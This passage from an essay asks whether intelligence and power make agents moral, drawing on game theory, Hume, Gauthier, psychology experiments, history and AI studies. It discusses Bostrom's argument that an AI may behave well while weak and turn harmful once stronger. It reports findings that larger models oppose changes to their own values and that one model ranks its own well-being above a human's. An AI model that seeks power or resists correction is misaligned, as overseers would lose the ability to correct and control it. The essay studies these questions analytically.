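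Suppose one player is stronger than the other. When cooperation ends, she can take by force some of what she used to get by agreement, so she receives more than 1 in each later round. Her threshold becomes (5 − 3) divided by the difference between 5 and her new payoff. If the weight is the chance of meeting again, we can work out how many meetings she must expect on average for cooperating to benefit her more than defecting.

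| Stronger player's payoff after a breakdown | Lowest weight at which she gains by cooperating | Average number of meetings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 3 |
| 2.5 | 0.8 | 5 |
| 2.9 | 0.95 | 21 |
| 3 or more | no weight below 1 is enough | no number is enough |

At 3, she loses nothing when cooperation ends, so any gain from defecting today leaves her better off overall. She may understand the value of cooperation and still not need this partner.

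The weaker player can try to save the arrangement by offering the stronger player better terms. Suppose he gives her 4 in each round and keeps 2. Even if a breakdown would bring her 3, she now gains by cooperating at any weight of 0.5 or more. He also gains if his own weight is at least 0.75, since a breakdown would leave him with 1. They then keep cooperating, but what he gives her is closer to tribute than to fair exchange.

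### Hume and Gauthier on unequal partners

Hume had described the extreme case in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). He imagined a rational species living among us, so weak in body and mind that it could never make us feel its resentment, however badly we provoked it. He thought we would owe these creatures gentle treatment out of humanity but, strictly speaking, no justice, and they could have no property except what we allowed them to keep. On his account, justice exists because it is useful to the people who keep its rules, and rules that restrained us towards these creatures would not benefit us.

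In *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*, Zagorac calls the paragraph controversial and connects it with a rough equality of power. In *Hume on Resentment*, the philosopher Annette Baier points out that such creatures could still obey orders, give up their possessions and resent their position. But they would have no part in making the conventions that create rights and duties, and would get no benefit from them.

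Hume thought human beings stand in this relation to animals. He added that Europeans were tempted to imagine themselves equally superior to the Indians of America, and so threw off every restraint of justice and even of humanity. Superior power was dangerous here partly because the stronger side exaggerated it. French planters in Saint-Domingue also overestimated their power. The people they had enslaved rose against them in 1791 and by 1804 had founded an independent Haiti. The risk of such a mistake gives a strong agent some reason for caution, although a more intelligent agent would misjudge its victims less often.

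Humanity, in Hume's sense, is a feeling for others that does not depend on what they can do to us. A powerful agent with this feeling may protect the weak, as many people do, but becoming stronger will not give the feeling to an agent that lacks it.

The Canadian philosopher David Gauthier tried to justify moral restraint without relying on feelings. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he argued that rational agents do best for themselves by becoming "constrained maximisers". A constrained maximiser cooperates with people she expects to cooperate, even in a single meeting where she could safely cheat them. She gains because others can partly tell what sort of person she is and offer her opportunities they would not offer a cheat.

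Whether this works depends on how well people can read one another. If the payoffs are again 5, 3, 1 and 0, and half of a population are constrained maximisers while the rest cheat whenever they gain by it, the constrained maximisers do better than the cheats only if the chance that two of them recognise each other is more than 2.5 times the chance that a cheat fools one of them. For someone strong enough to get 2.5 without cooperation, it must be more than 10 times that chance. Someone who can get 3 without cooperation does better by cheating, however well people read one another.

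Gauthier accepted that when two parties are unequal, one may do best by coercing the other, and that his theory gives that party no reason to refrain. He wrote that people benefit from horses without cooperating with them. He also placed animals and people with severe congenital disabilities outside any morality based on mutual advantage. Buchanan and Powell found the protection of these same groups hard to explain by natural selection.

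He did add that bargainers must not start from advantages they gained by making others worse off, which would rule out a robber's bargain with his victim. But on his theory, an agent has reason to accept this rule only if it needs the other party's willing cooperation, so a conqueror who can simply take the harvest has no reason to accept it.

### Power as a means to most goals

An agent can want power purely as a means to its other goals. Bostrom argues that some intermediate aims are useful for almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents are likely to adopt them. He calls this the instrumental convergence thesis. These aims include staying alive, improving one's own thinking, and getting better technology and more resources. For example, a doctor who wants to wipe out malaria needs money, laboratories and influence over governments, and someone who wanted to spread it would find them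 useful too.

This is why we learn so little about an agent's goals from seeing it seek power. Suppose we think a newcomer is as likely to have good final goals as bad ones, and that nine out of ten agents of either kind would try to gather resources. If we then see the newcomer gather resources, we should still think good and bad goals equally likely. We may learn more from an agent's methods, since someone who avoids fraud when fraud would be quicker and safer probably cares about something besides the result.

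Even modest goals can lead a machine to seek large amounts of resources. Bostrom imagines a machine that has to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check that there really were 32, and it would keep checking as long as doing so used up nothing it cared about. A superintelligence that cared only about its home planet could still use material from other star systems to build defences for that planet.

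Bostrom allows that gathering resources may not be worth the effort for an agent with poor technology, and that an agent with rivals of similar strength has to consider how they will react. He thinks we do not yet fully understand the second case. But a superintelligence without serious rivals would have reason to acquire resources without limit under an extremely wide range of final goals.

An agent's good behaviour while it is weak is therefore poor evidence too. Bostrom describes a machine whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi, and which treats people well because doing so currently produces more digits. If destroying people came to produce more, its behaviour would "instantly take a sinister turn". This would not require a new goal or a mistake in its earlier reasoning. The machine would be in the same position as the stronger player in the repeated game once her payoff after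 a breakdown reached 3.

The exception is an agent that has already made keeping its promises a final goal so that partners who can inspect its goals will deal with it. It would keep its word even after it no longer needed those partners.

### Experiments on power

Psychologists have studied whether power changes how people treat others or only lets them do what they already wanted. DeCelles and colleagues (2012), in *Does power corrupt or enable?*, tested this with 173 working adults and 102 undergraduates. They first measured moral identity, meaning how important it is to people to have traits such as fairness and generosity. Some participants then wrote about a time they felt powerful, while others wrote about an ordinary day.

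Smithsonian Magazine's *Why Power Corrupts* describes a test of undergraduates who had written about either an ordinary day or feeling powerful. The students believed that they shared a pool of 500 points with other people, and each could take up to ten. Taking more improved a student's chance of winning a $100 lottery, but if the group took too many, there would be no lottery. Students who had written about an ordinary day took about 6.5 points each, whatever their moral identity. Among those who had written about feeling powerful, people with a weak moral identity took about 7.5 and people with a strong one about 5.5. A survey of working adults also linked a sense of power to more self-interest in people with a weak moral identity and less in people with a strong one.

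DeCelles and colleagues traced the difference to moral awareness. Feeling powerful made people with a strong moral identity more alert to the moral side of a situation and others less alert. Nautilus reports a related finding, that feeling powerful increased selfishness in European Americans and reduced it in Asian Americans. These results fit the idea that power brings out values people already have. But 102 students are a small sample for showing opposite effects in two groups, and writing about power doesn't give participants actual control over anyone else.

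In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015) describe experiments in which leaders decided what they and their followers would be paid. The researchers took participants from a Swiss university and randomly assigned them to be leaders or followers, so the leaders had not sought power (Government Executive, 2014). A leader could choose an option that benefited the group, or one that paid the leader more but reduced the group's total. Some leaders had more followers than others, and some had more freedom in choosing the payments. In the first study, with 478 participants, each kind of power separately predicted more choices that enriched the leader at the group's expense.

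The second study followed 240 people over time. Honest participants started out as better leaders, but honesty "did not shield leaders from the corruptive effect of power". Corruption was highest among leaders who had both a lot of power and high testosterone at the start.

This result is less encouraging than the one about moral identity, and the two are hard to reconcile. The studies measured different traits, and students who had just recalled feeling powerful may not behave like leaders making repeated profitable decisions. The followers in the Swiss game also resembled Hume's weak creatures, because the leaders had complete control over the payments. If more followers also meant more people to take from, greater temptation may explain part of the effect.

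The best-known studies concern social class, which is at most a rough substitute for power. *Higher social class predicts increased unethical behavior* (Piff, Stancato and colleagues, 2012) reported that, across seven studies, upper-class people were more likely to break traffic laws, take valued goods from others, lie in negotiations and cheat to win a prize. The psychologist Gregory Francis thought the results were too consistent to be credible. According to Discover's *Rich people may not be so unethical*, he calculated that even if the effect was real, there was only about a 2 per cent chance that all seven studies would find it with such small samples.

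Later attempts to repeat the work have mostly gone against it:

- Jung, Smeets and colleagues (2023), in *Social status and unethical behavior*, repeated the two driving studies. The University of Amsterdam (2023) reports that their team crossed a road in Berkeley 394 times and watched 683 cars at another spot. Drivers of expensive cars behaved no worse than drivers of cheap ones.
- In Austria, *The relationship between social class and unethical and prosocial (traffic) behavior* (2023) tested 374 drivers at a marked crossing, against 152 in the original study. It found no link between the status of the car and the 19 per cent of drivers who failed to stop.
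- Batruch, Sommet and Autin (2025), in *Advancing the psychology of social class with large-scale replications in four countries*, surveyed 33,536 people. In an imaginary negotiation, people of higher class were slightly less likely to deceive in the United States, France and India, and there was no clear difference in Switzerland.

FORRT's *Higher social class predicts increased unethical behavior*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists two failed replications and one mixed result. The Austrian paper also cites three studies that did find worse behaviour among the upper class, but the claim that wealth in general makes people unethical has little support left. This doesn't refute the Swiss experiment, because a rich driver has no more authority over a pedestrian than a poor one.

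*People from Higher Social Classes are Slightly More Prosocial* (Wu, 2025) describes a much larger review of 471 studies with 2.34 million participants, in which people of higher class were a little more helpful and generous. They were more generous than others only when people could see them. This may be because they care about their reputation, as an intelligent devil would. But only a few of the studies compared public with private generosity, and Batruch and colleagues found no such pattern when they tested a similar claim.

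### Whether survival selects for wisdom

Even if power often corrupts, those it corrupts might use it to destroy themselves. The American astronomer Carl Sagan argued that technical civilisations pass through a dangerous period when they first acquire weapons that could destroy them. In a 1983 paper with William Newman, he wrote that aggressive civilisations do not survive long once they have such weapons, and that those that survive have learned to live with other groups in mutual respect. If we ever met a civilisation much older than ours, we could therefore expect it to be wise.

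Selection of this kind can be very strong. Imagine 990,000 reckless civilisations that each run a 1 per cent risk of destroying themselves every year, and 10,000 careful ones that each run a 0.01 per cent risk. After a thousand years, about 43 reckless civilisations and 9,050 careful ones will be left. Careful civilisations, which were one in a hundred at the start, will make up almost all the survivors.

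Yet a civilisation can be careful without being good. Suppose 9,000 of the careful ones were tyrannies and 1,000 were just. If both kinds ran the same risk, there would still be nine tyrannies for every just society after a thousand years. Now suppose tyranny raises the yearly risk to 0.1 per cent. After a thousand years about 3,300 tyrannies would remain, still far more than the 905 just societies. After ten thousand years there would probably be no tyrannies, while about 370 just societies would survive. Sagan's conclusion therefore depends on whether injustice itself makes a civilisation more likely to destroy itself, and on how long we wait.

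Human history gives some reason to doubt that power strengthens the reasons for moral restraint. Sparta, which Rousseau admired for its virtue, kept the helots of Messenia in bondage for roughly three centuries. According to Plutarch, Spartan officials declared war on the helots every year so that killing them would not count as a crime. The Spartans feared revolts and responded with terror. In the twentieth century, fear of mutual destruction helped keep the United States and the Soviet Union from fighting each other directly, but it did not protect the people of Vietnam and Afghanistan, who could not threaten either country with destruction.

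A civilisation can also survive by luck. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report to be a false alarm. His good judgement doesn't show that either government was wise. We also can't estimate how often technical civilisations destroy themselves, because we know of only one, and it has had nuclear weapons for less than a century. Sagan's argument would hold even if nearly all of them destroyed themselves, so it does not imply that ours will improve.

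Sagan's best reply would be that technology eventually arms everyone. If a small group could build a weapon able to kill millions, no society could safely mistreat anyone, and nobody would be as helpless as the creatures Hume imagined. The powerful would then have a reason to remove grievances, but also to watch everyone constantly. Bostrom argued in 2019 that a civilisation facing such weapons might need extremely effective policing to survive. Its rulers could use the same police against people who objected to injustice.

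## Evidence from human conduct and history

Researchers can test whether people who are more intelligent, or who have thought more about ethics, behave better. Historians can ask whether societies treated people better as they learned more. Both kinds of evidence come from real people, unlike Kant's devils and Sagan's civilisations, which are imaginary.

### Intelligence and violent crime

Frisell, Pawitan and Långström (2012), in *Is the Association between General Cognitive Ability and Violent Crime Caused by Family-Level Confounders?*, linked military and court records for 700,514 men born in Sweden between 1961 and 1975. Military service was compulsory, so nearly all Swedish men took an intelligence test at about eighteen, scored on a nine-point scale with an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. The researchers looked for convictions up to 2009 for violent offences such as assault,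 robbery, threats and homicide.

Across the whole scale, men with lower scores were more likely to have a violent conviction. Among the brothers in the data, men without such a conviction averaged 5.2 and men with one averaged 3.8. In Frisell and his colleagues' statistical model, the coefficient was −0.19 per point, so if men with a certain score had a 6 per cent risk of conviction, men scoring two points higher would have a risk of about 2.7 per cent.

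Boys who score well may also come from calmer or richer homes, so the researchers compared brothers with each other:

| Comparison | Coefficient per point |
|---|---|
| Full brothers, compared with all other men in their group | −0.19 |
| Half-brothers raised apart, compared with each other | −0.16 |
| Half-brothers raised together, compared with each other | −0.13 |
| Full brothers, compared with each other | −0.10 |

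At −0.10, an extra two points would lower a 6 per cent risk only to about 4 per cent. Some of this weakening is statistical, because errors in the test matter more when comparing similar people. But Frisell and colleagues calculated that such errors would probably weaken the figure for full brothers only to between −0.14 and −0.17. Something that brothers share in childhood therefore explains part of the link between intelligence and crime. About half of the link remains, and a trait such as impulsiveness could account for some of that. Less intelligent offenders may also be easier to catch and convict.

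Even if intelligence makes men less violent, it need not do so by giving them better values. A man who can earn a good salary has less reason to rob a shop, and a man who thinks ahead will consider the risk of prison. The researchers also counted only violent offences, so an intelligent man who committed fraud would not count as an offender. They mention clinical studies in which more intelligent people with psychopathic personalities were, if anything, more prone to violence. If that is right, intelligence may help people who lack concern for others to do more harm.

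### Intelligence and cooperation

Economists have tested more directly whether intelligent people are kinder or just better at seeing what is in their own interest. In *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019) gave British university students an intelligence test and invited them back two days later to play games for money. They put students with higher and lower scores in separate sessions without telling them why. All versions of the experiment together had 792 participants.

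In the main game, a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, each player received 48 if both cooperated and 25 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 50 and the other got 12. After each round, the pair had a 75 per cent chance of playing another, so a match lasted four rounds on average. Each player was then matched with someone new. Both groups cooperated at similar rates in the first few matches. By the end, the students with higher scores cooperated 80 to 90 per cent of the time and the others about 40 per cent.

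Several details suggest that the more intelligent students were pursuing their own interests more skilfully:

- The two groups behaved alike in the very first round, and they were equally likely to say afterwards that they had cooperated because it was right or because it felt nice.
- The less intelligent students more often defected just after both players had cooperated. This gained them 2 points at once and cost them far more later.
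- In a game where nobody could gain by breaking a successful arrangement, both groups cooperated equally well.
- When the chance of another round fell to 50 per cent, cooperation was low in both groups, apart from one unusual session.

Proto and colleagues conclude that more intelligent people are "not unconditional cooperators", but their partners still benefited. A student earned about 3 points less per round in a session of people with low intelligence test scores than the same student would have earned in a mixed session, where the more intelligent players did not gain at the others' expense.

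This may depend on players not knowing who is more intelligent. In later experiments, reported in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues told players how intelligent their partners were. This reduced cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because the more intelligent player in a pair trusted the other less. In one version of a game where two players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes, the more intelligent players tried to force their preferred outcome.

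### Ethics professors

Condorcet thought that people would behave better if someone taught them the principles of morality. Professors of ethics know these principles as well as anyone, so the American philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust spent several years checking how ethicists behave. *The Behavior of Ethicists* (2014) lists 18 measures, most of which compare ethicists with philosophers in other fields. Some rely on professors' own reports. For others, the researchers checked voting records, counted the cups people left behind at conferences, or sent professors emails that seemed to come from students.

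They found no statistically significant difference on 15 of the 18 main measures. Ethicists answered 62 per cent of the emails, other philosophers 59 per cent and professors in other departments 58 per cent. Two measures of charity gave mixed results. Ethicists clearly did worse on only one measure, missing library books. Of the ethics books that were off the shelf, 8.5 per cent were missing or more than a year overdue, compared with 5.7 per cent of other philosophy books. With 18 measures, chance alone would produce about one such result.

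When Schwitzgebel and Rust combined 17 of the measures with equal weight, ethicists fell short of the norm 30.1 per cent of the time and other philosophers 31.0 per cent. A simple count of all the observations gave a difference of 0.3 percentage points. The margin of error ran from 1.5 points in the ethicists' favour to 0.8 points against them, so any overall difference on these measures is probably small. However, the measures were chosen partly for convenience and did not include how gently ethicists treat their children.

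The survey answers about meat show how belief and conduct can come apart:

| | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Other professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said that regularly eating the meat of mammals is morally bad | 60% | 45% | 19% |
| Ate it at their last evening meal | 37% | 33% | 45% |

In *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, Schwitzgebel and Rust (2011) described several possible effects of moral reflection. It might improve both belief and conduct, change neither, or supply excuses for what people already wanted to do. It might also lead people to moral truths without changing how they behave. The answers about eating meat fit this last possibility best, if eating meat is wrong. The comparison between ethicists and their colleagues assumes that ethicists were no worse to begin with. If ethics attracts people with weak consciences, reflection may have improved them,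 but only to the average.

Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner repeated the survey with 417 professors in German-speaking countries, as Open Culture's *Do Ethicists Behave Better Than the Rest of Us?* (2019) reports. They too found that ethicists behaved no better on most questions. Meat was an exception, because the ethicists condemned eating it more strongly and reported eating less of it.

### Ethics students

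Students may be easier to influence than their professors. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020), in *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, divided 1,332 students at a Californian university into two groups. One group read an article against eating factory-farmed meat and discussed it for fifty minutes, while the other did the same with an article about giving to charity. Both could also watch a short film on their topic. Beforehand, Cokelet and Singer expected the students who read about meat to buy less of it, while Schwitzgebel expected no detectable change.

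Schwitzgebel was wrong. Campus restaurants supplied receipts for 495 of the students. Before the class, 52 per cent of each group's purchases of at least $4.99 contained meat. Afterwards the figure fell to 45 per cent among students who had discussed meat and stayed at 52 per cent among the others. Few if any students became vegetarians, so many must have cut down a little, and the change seems to have lasted at least several weeks.

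The result has weaknesses, as the researchers could not fully randomise who attended which class, and all the assistants who taught the material on meat were vegetarians. Only about a third of the students used the $10 campus restaurant voucher they were given, and 90 per cent of those bought meat or fish, whichever topic they had studied. The classes did change opinions, with 43 per cent of students who had discussed meat agreeing that eating factory-farmed animals is unethical, compared with 29 per cent of the others. But students' opinions were only weakly correlated with what they bought (−0.13).

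In *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2021), the same researchers tried to separate the effect of the arguments from that of the film, which shows animals in factory farms. All the students discussed the article, but only half the classes watched the film. Agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose by 16 percentage points with the film and 19 without it. The share of larger purchases containing meat fell from 51 to 37 per cent among students who saw the film, but only from 50 to 47 per cent among those who did not. Only 113 students had usable receipts, so the comparison of purchases is rough. The results suggest that the arguments were enough to change students' beliefs, but that the film did more to reduce how often they bought meat.

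Schwitzgebel and colleagues also describe an experiment by Jalil, Tasoff and Bustamante, who taught economics students about the effects of meat on health and the climate. The share of the students' purchases containing meat fell from about 58 to 54 per cent, then gradually rose again over the year. In a longer follow-up published in 2023, Jalil and his co-authors reported that the reduction lasted three years.

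Students and professors may differ because people imitate their peers. A class can convince a student that other students are giving up meat, while a professor already knows what his colleagues eat. Professors may also have made any changes back when they were students. In either case, moral teaching can improve conduct, but even a lifetime of it doesn't guarantee improvement.

### Reasoning for one's own side

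Reasoning can also serve a loyalty that someone already has. Dan Kahan, a professor of law and psychology at Yale, studied this in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017) with Ellen Peters and other colleagues. They gave 1,111 Americans a short test of skill with numbers, then showed some of them the results of an imaginary trial of a skin cream:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
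|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 |

Of the people who used the cream, 75 per cent got better, compared with 84 per cent of those who did not use it. At first glance the cream seems to work, because 223 is the largest number. People who were good with numbers were more likely to notice that those who used it got better at a lower rate.

Other participants saw the same figures, relabelled to show whether crime had fallen or risen in cities that had banned people from carrying concealed handguns and in cities that had not. The figures favoured the ban in one version and counted against it in the other. People were more likely to get the right answer when it suited their politics, by about 25 percentage points among those who were poor with numbers and about 45 among those who were good with them. Kahan's explanation is that people accept a first impression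 they like, and that those who are good with numbers look more closely when they dislike it.

Later researchers have had trouble repeating this result. Ballarini and Sloman found in 2017 that politics biased people's answers, but the bias was no greater among people who were good with numbers. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand reached a similar conclusion in 2023 from a large sample chosen to represent the American public. The claim that skill makes people more partisan is therefore doubtful. The studies also don't show that skill makes people impartial, which Condorcet's hope requires.

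### The Nuremberg defendants

In 1945 the American psychologist Gustave Gilbert gave an intelligence test to 21 of the leading Nazis awaiting trial at Nuremberg. They averaged 128, compared with 100 in the general population. The banker Hjalmar Schacht, whom the court acquitted, scored highest, with 143. Arthur Seyss-Inquart was second with 141. He had governed the occupied Netherlands while the Germans deported more than 100,000 Jews from the country and murdered most of them. Julius Streicher, who published a violently antisemitic newspaper, scored lowest, with 106.

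We can't tell from these scores whether intelligent people were more or less likely to become Nazis. The defendants had risen to the top of a large state, and people who do that usually score above average whatever they believe. Gilbert had no comparison group of ordinary Germans or equally senior people who had resisted. But Seyss-Inquart's case alone shows that a highly intelligent person can organise terrible crimes.

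Highly educated people have also taken part in atrocities. Eight of the fifteen officials who met at Wannsee in January 1942 to coordinate the murder of Europe's Jews had doctorates. Schwitzgebel and colleagues mention that German ethicists were no less likely than other German professors to join the Nazi party in the 1930s.

### The dispute over declining violence

These cases are compatible with a general trend toward better conduct, which the psychologist Steven Pinker argued for in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011). Historians estimate that late medieval Europe had twenty or more homicides per 100,000 people each year, and that western Europe had about one by the middle of the twentieth century. Governments gave up judicial torture and stopped burning heretics. The great powers have not fought one another directly since the Korean War.

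Pinker credits the decline in violence to several causes, including stronger states, trade and the growing influence of women. He also credits reasoning, which he compares to an escalator, an image he borrows from Singer. Scores on intelligence tests rose by about three points a decade through the twentieth century, with larger gains on questions that require abstract thought. Pinker suggests that people who were better at thinking abstractly also became better at seeing things from a stranger's position. He does not claim that the decline must continue.

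The timing of changes in homicide doesn't fit this last cause well. Most of the fall in European homicide came before the twentieth century, while states were gaining control over their territory. In the United States, the murder rate roughly doubled between the early 1960s and 1980 while test scores were rising, then fell by about half in the 1990s. A cause that works slowly and in one direction can't by itself explain such a rise and fall.

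The sharpest dispute is about war. In *On the Statistical Properties and Tail Risk of Violent Conflicts* (2016), Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Nicholas Taleb examined wars over the past two thousand years. A few rare, enormous wars account for most of the deaths, so a long gap between such wars is weak evidence of a decline. If a war of this size broke out at random once a century on average, there would be about a 45 per cent chance of getting through any given eighty years without one. Cirillo and Taleb concluded that the data do not show a decline. Pinker replied that he had discussed such wars in his book, and that he was describing a past decline, not predicting that it would last.

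The computer scientist Aaron Clauset made a similar point in 2018 using records of 95 wars between states since 1823. He estimated that the peace since 1945 would have to last another 100 to 140 years before we could distinguish it from luck.

In *Only the Dead* (2019), the political scientist Bear Braumoeller examined how readily states go to war when they have the opportunity, and found no steady decline over two centuries. States became less likely to start conflicts after the Cold War, but for much of the time before that they had been growing more likely to. He also found no sign that wars had become less likely to grow into very large ones.

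Other statisticians disagree. Cunen, Hjort and Nygård reported in 2020 that the number of deaths in wars between states shifted downward, most likely around 1950. They used the sizes of all the wars in their data, whereas some earlier researchers concentrated on the largest.

The Peace Research Institute Oslo counted 61 conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, more than in any other year since 1946. About 129,000 people died in the fighting in these conflicts, or 1.6 for every 100,000 people worldwide. This rate is far below that of the Korean War, so the risk of dying in battle has fallen since then even though the number of conflicts has risen.

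People also disagree about whether the morally relevant number is each person's risk of dying in war or the total killed. The world has about eight times as many people as it had in 1800, so if the risk had halved since then, four times as many people would die in war. Pinker thinks the risk is the right measure because it shows how safe a person's life is, but someone who cares about the number of victims could call the same history a decline.

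Peace does not show that people have better values, either, since governments may keep it only out of fear of each other's nuclear weapons.

### The abolition of slavery

The British campaign against the slave trade is better evidence of moral change, because a desire for profit is unlikely to explain it. Parliament banned the trade in 1807, when it was still profitable, and Britain then spent decades trying to stop other nations from continuing it. The political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated in 1999 that this effort cost Britain almost 2 per cent of its national income every year for sixty years, and that about 5,000 British people died in it.

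Arguments contributed to British abolition. Campaigners published accounts of the slave trade, and in 1792 they sent Parliament 519 petitions against it. They also distributed a print showing hundreds of people packed into the hold of the slave ship *Brookes*. Kaufmann and Pape put more weight on religion and party politics. Many of the campaigners were Protestants outside the established church who wanted to cleanse their own country of sin, and for a time governments needed their votes. Rebellions by enslaved people also pushed the government to act. Since all these causes worked together, it is hard to say how much of the change came from better reasoning.

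Growing knowledge also helped slavery expand. In 1793 Eli Whitney invented a machine that quickly separated cotton fibre from its seeds, which made cotton far more profitable to grow. The number of people enslaved in the United States rose from about 700,000 in 1790 to almost 4 million in 1860. Thomas Jefferson, one of the most learned Americans of his time, wrote that slavery was a moral wrong, yet he owned more than 600 people during his life and freed very few.

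Abolition has also been incomplete. The International Labour Organization and its partners estimated that about 28 million people were in forced labour in 2021. But almost every government now forbids slavery, so these people's captors usually have to break the law.

### Factory farming

Since the abolition of slavery, people have used science to farm animals on a scale no earlier society could have managed. Schwitzgebel and colleagues cite an estimate that if Americans ate 3 per cent less meat, 256 million fewer land animals would live and die on farms each year, and that 98 per cent of those spared would have lived in factory farms. This implies that the United States raises about 8.5 billion land animals a year.

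Much of this depends on advances in knowledge. Antibiotics and vaccines let farmers keep thousands of birds together without losing most of them to disease. Geneticists have made chickens grow much faster. In 2014 Martin Zuidhof and other Canadian researchers raised birds of a 1957 breed and a 2005 breed on the same feed. At eight weeks the older breed weighed about 0.9 kilograms and the newer one 4.2. Birds that grow this fast often have trouble walking.

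The people who made these discoveries mostly wanted to make food cheaper, and they did. Whether the result is a moral disaster depends on how much animal suffering counts. If it counts even a small fraction as much as human suffering, there are enough animals for their suffering to outweigh a good deal of progress elsewhere. Pinker includes concern for animals among the improvements he describes, and many countries have passed laws against cruelty to animals. But world meat production has grown about fivefold since 1961, and most of the increase has come from intensive farms.

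### From human beings to other minds

If later research confirms that greater intelligence makes people less violent and more cooperative, it would be reasonable to expect some benefit from better schooling or childhood nutrition. It would still be risky to draw conclusions about a different kind of mind, because a correlation within one group depends on what its members have in common. Taller schoolchildren, for example, tend to read better because they are older, but this link between height and reading does not extend to other species.

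The Swedish men in Frisell's study nearly all had some sympathy for others. They feared prison, needed jobs and lived among people who could punish them. Intelligence may have reduced violence by helping them act on these motives. An agent that felt no sympathy and feared no punishment would lack these motives, and greater intelligence might make it more dangerous.

A rationalist could reply that human beings are not intelligent enough to test whether intelligence guarantees moral improvement. Perhaps Seyss-Inquart would have recognized that his crimes were wrong if he had been a thousand times cleverer. No study of people can support or exclude this, since no person is that clever. Intelligent criminals refute the claim that human-level intelligence guarantees moral improvement, but not the claim that some higher level would.

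Comparisons between species give a little more evidence. Chimpanzees are much better than sheep at solving problems, but they raid and kill their neighbours. Michael Wilson and his colleagues reported in 2014 that researchers had observed, inferred or suspected 152 killings by chimpanzees over five decades. They found only one suspected killing among bonobos, which are about as intelligent as chimpanzees and as closely related to us. Researchers had watched fewer bonobos, but the rate was still much lower. The two species probably differ less in how well they think than in what they want and how they live.

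## Evidence from AI systems

AI systems should be a better test of whether intelligence brings good values than chimpanzees and bonobos, whose differences nobody chose. Developers can decide how capable to make an AI system and, to some extent, how to train it to behave. The main difficulty is that they train these systems for good conduct, so that conduct may come from the training rather than from intelligence.

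After a language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, learns to predict human writing, its developers train it further on examples of good answers and on people's judgements about which of two answers is better. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) mentions that the chatbot Llama 2-Chat required more than 1.4 million such comparisons.

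Better conduct in a more intelligent AI model doesn't show that intelligence produced it. Suppose a company's old model gives harmful answers in 5 per cent of tests and its new, more intelligent model does so in 1 per cent. If the company also improved its training in good conduct, that training may explain the whole difference. A more intelligent model that behaves worse may likewise have had worse training. Models also absorb values from human writing before this training starts, as Heylighen argued.

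### Moral advice

The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who studied how honour helped to end foot-binding, also answers readers' moral problems in the New York Times column "The Ethicist". *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared his advice with that of OpenAI's GPT-4o. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated the advice on 50 dilemmas. They judged the model's advice to be more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's, and about equally nuanced. In another part of the research, people rated a GPT model's moral explanations slightly above those of ordinary participants.

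The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Scientific American that such results should be treated with skepticism, given how difficult the column's problems are. The raters may also have been responding to good writing. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* makes this criticism of a similar experiment, in which people compared ChatGPT's moral explanations with those of undergraduates.

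A model that always gave the answer people approve of might still not understand ethics. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) compares it to a system that perfectly predicts how people answer mathematical questions, including their mistakes. Such a system would repeat the common mistake that multiplying always makes a number bigger, because it would have learned what people believe about mathematics rather than mathematics itself.

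Dillion's result shows that a model can produce moral advice that people value, but not that the model would follow it, since the amoralist who teaches moral philosophy could also have scored well.

### Preferences in larger models

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 AI models pairs of outcomes and asked which they would prefer. The 500 outcomes ranged from receiving a kayak to a 10 per cent fall in global poverty. The models had to answer "A" or "B", and the researchers presented each pair in both orders because the order can affect the answer.

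They then tried to assign scores to the outcomes that would explain all of a model's choices. Each outcome's score varies at random around an average, μ, with a variance of σ². The probability that the model chooses outcome *x* over outcome *y* is then

Φ((μ<sub>x</sub> − μ<sub>y</sub>) / √(σ<sub>x</sub>² + σ<sub>y</sub>²)),

where Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If *x* averages 2, *y* averages 1 and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84 per cent of the time. The better the scores predict choices that the researchers set aside for testing, the more coherent the model's preferences are.

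Models that scored higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, had more coherent preferences. The largest models made circular choices, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, less than 1 per cent of the time. When they answered open-ended questions, they named the outcome with the highest preference score more than 60 per cent of the time.

But coherent preferences can be bad ones, as a consistent miser shows. Mazeika and colleagues found a mixture:

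- More capable models gave lower scores to outcomes in which an AI gains power by force, with some exceptions.
- Their liking for other kinds of power neither rose nor fell.
- Larger models were more opposed to future changes in their own values.
- GPT-4o's scores implied that one Japanese life was worth about ten American lives, and that its own well-being mattered more than that of a middle-class American.

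Only the first of these is clearly an improvement, and developers' training could explain it. The opposition to change fits Bostrom's prediction that agents will protect their goals, but Mazeika and colleagues point out that they measured stated preferences rather than actual resistance.

The more capable models also had more similar preferences. Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because the models learned from much the same text, which would spread errors as well as insights. The similarity may therefore not be a sign that intelligent minds converge on moral truth, as a rationalist might think. Mazeika and colleagues also showed that developers can change a model's preferences without making it larger. Training a small model on the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly raised its agreement with the assembly from 73 to 91 per cent.

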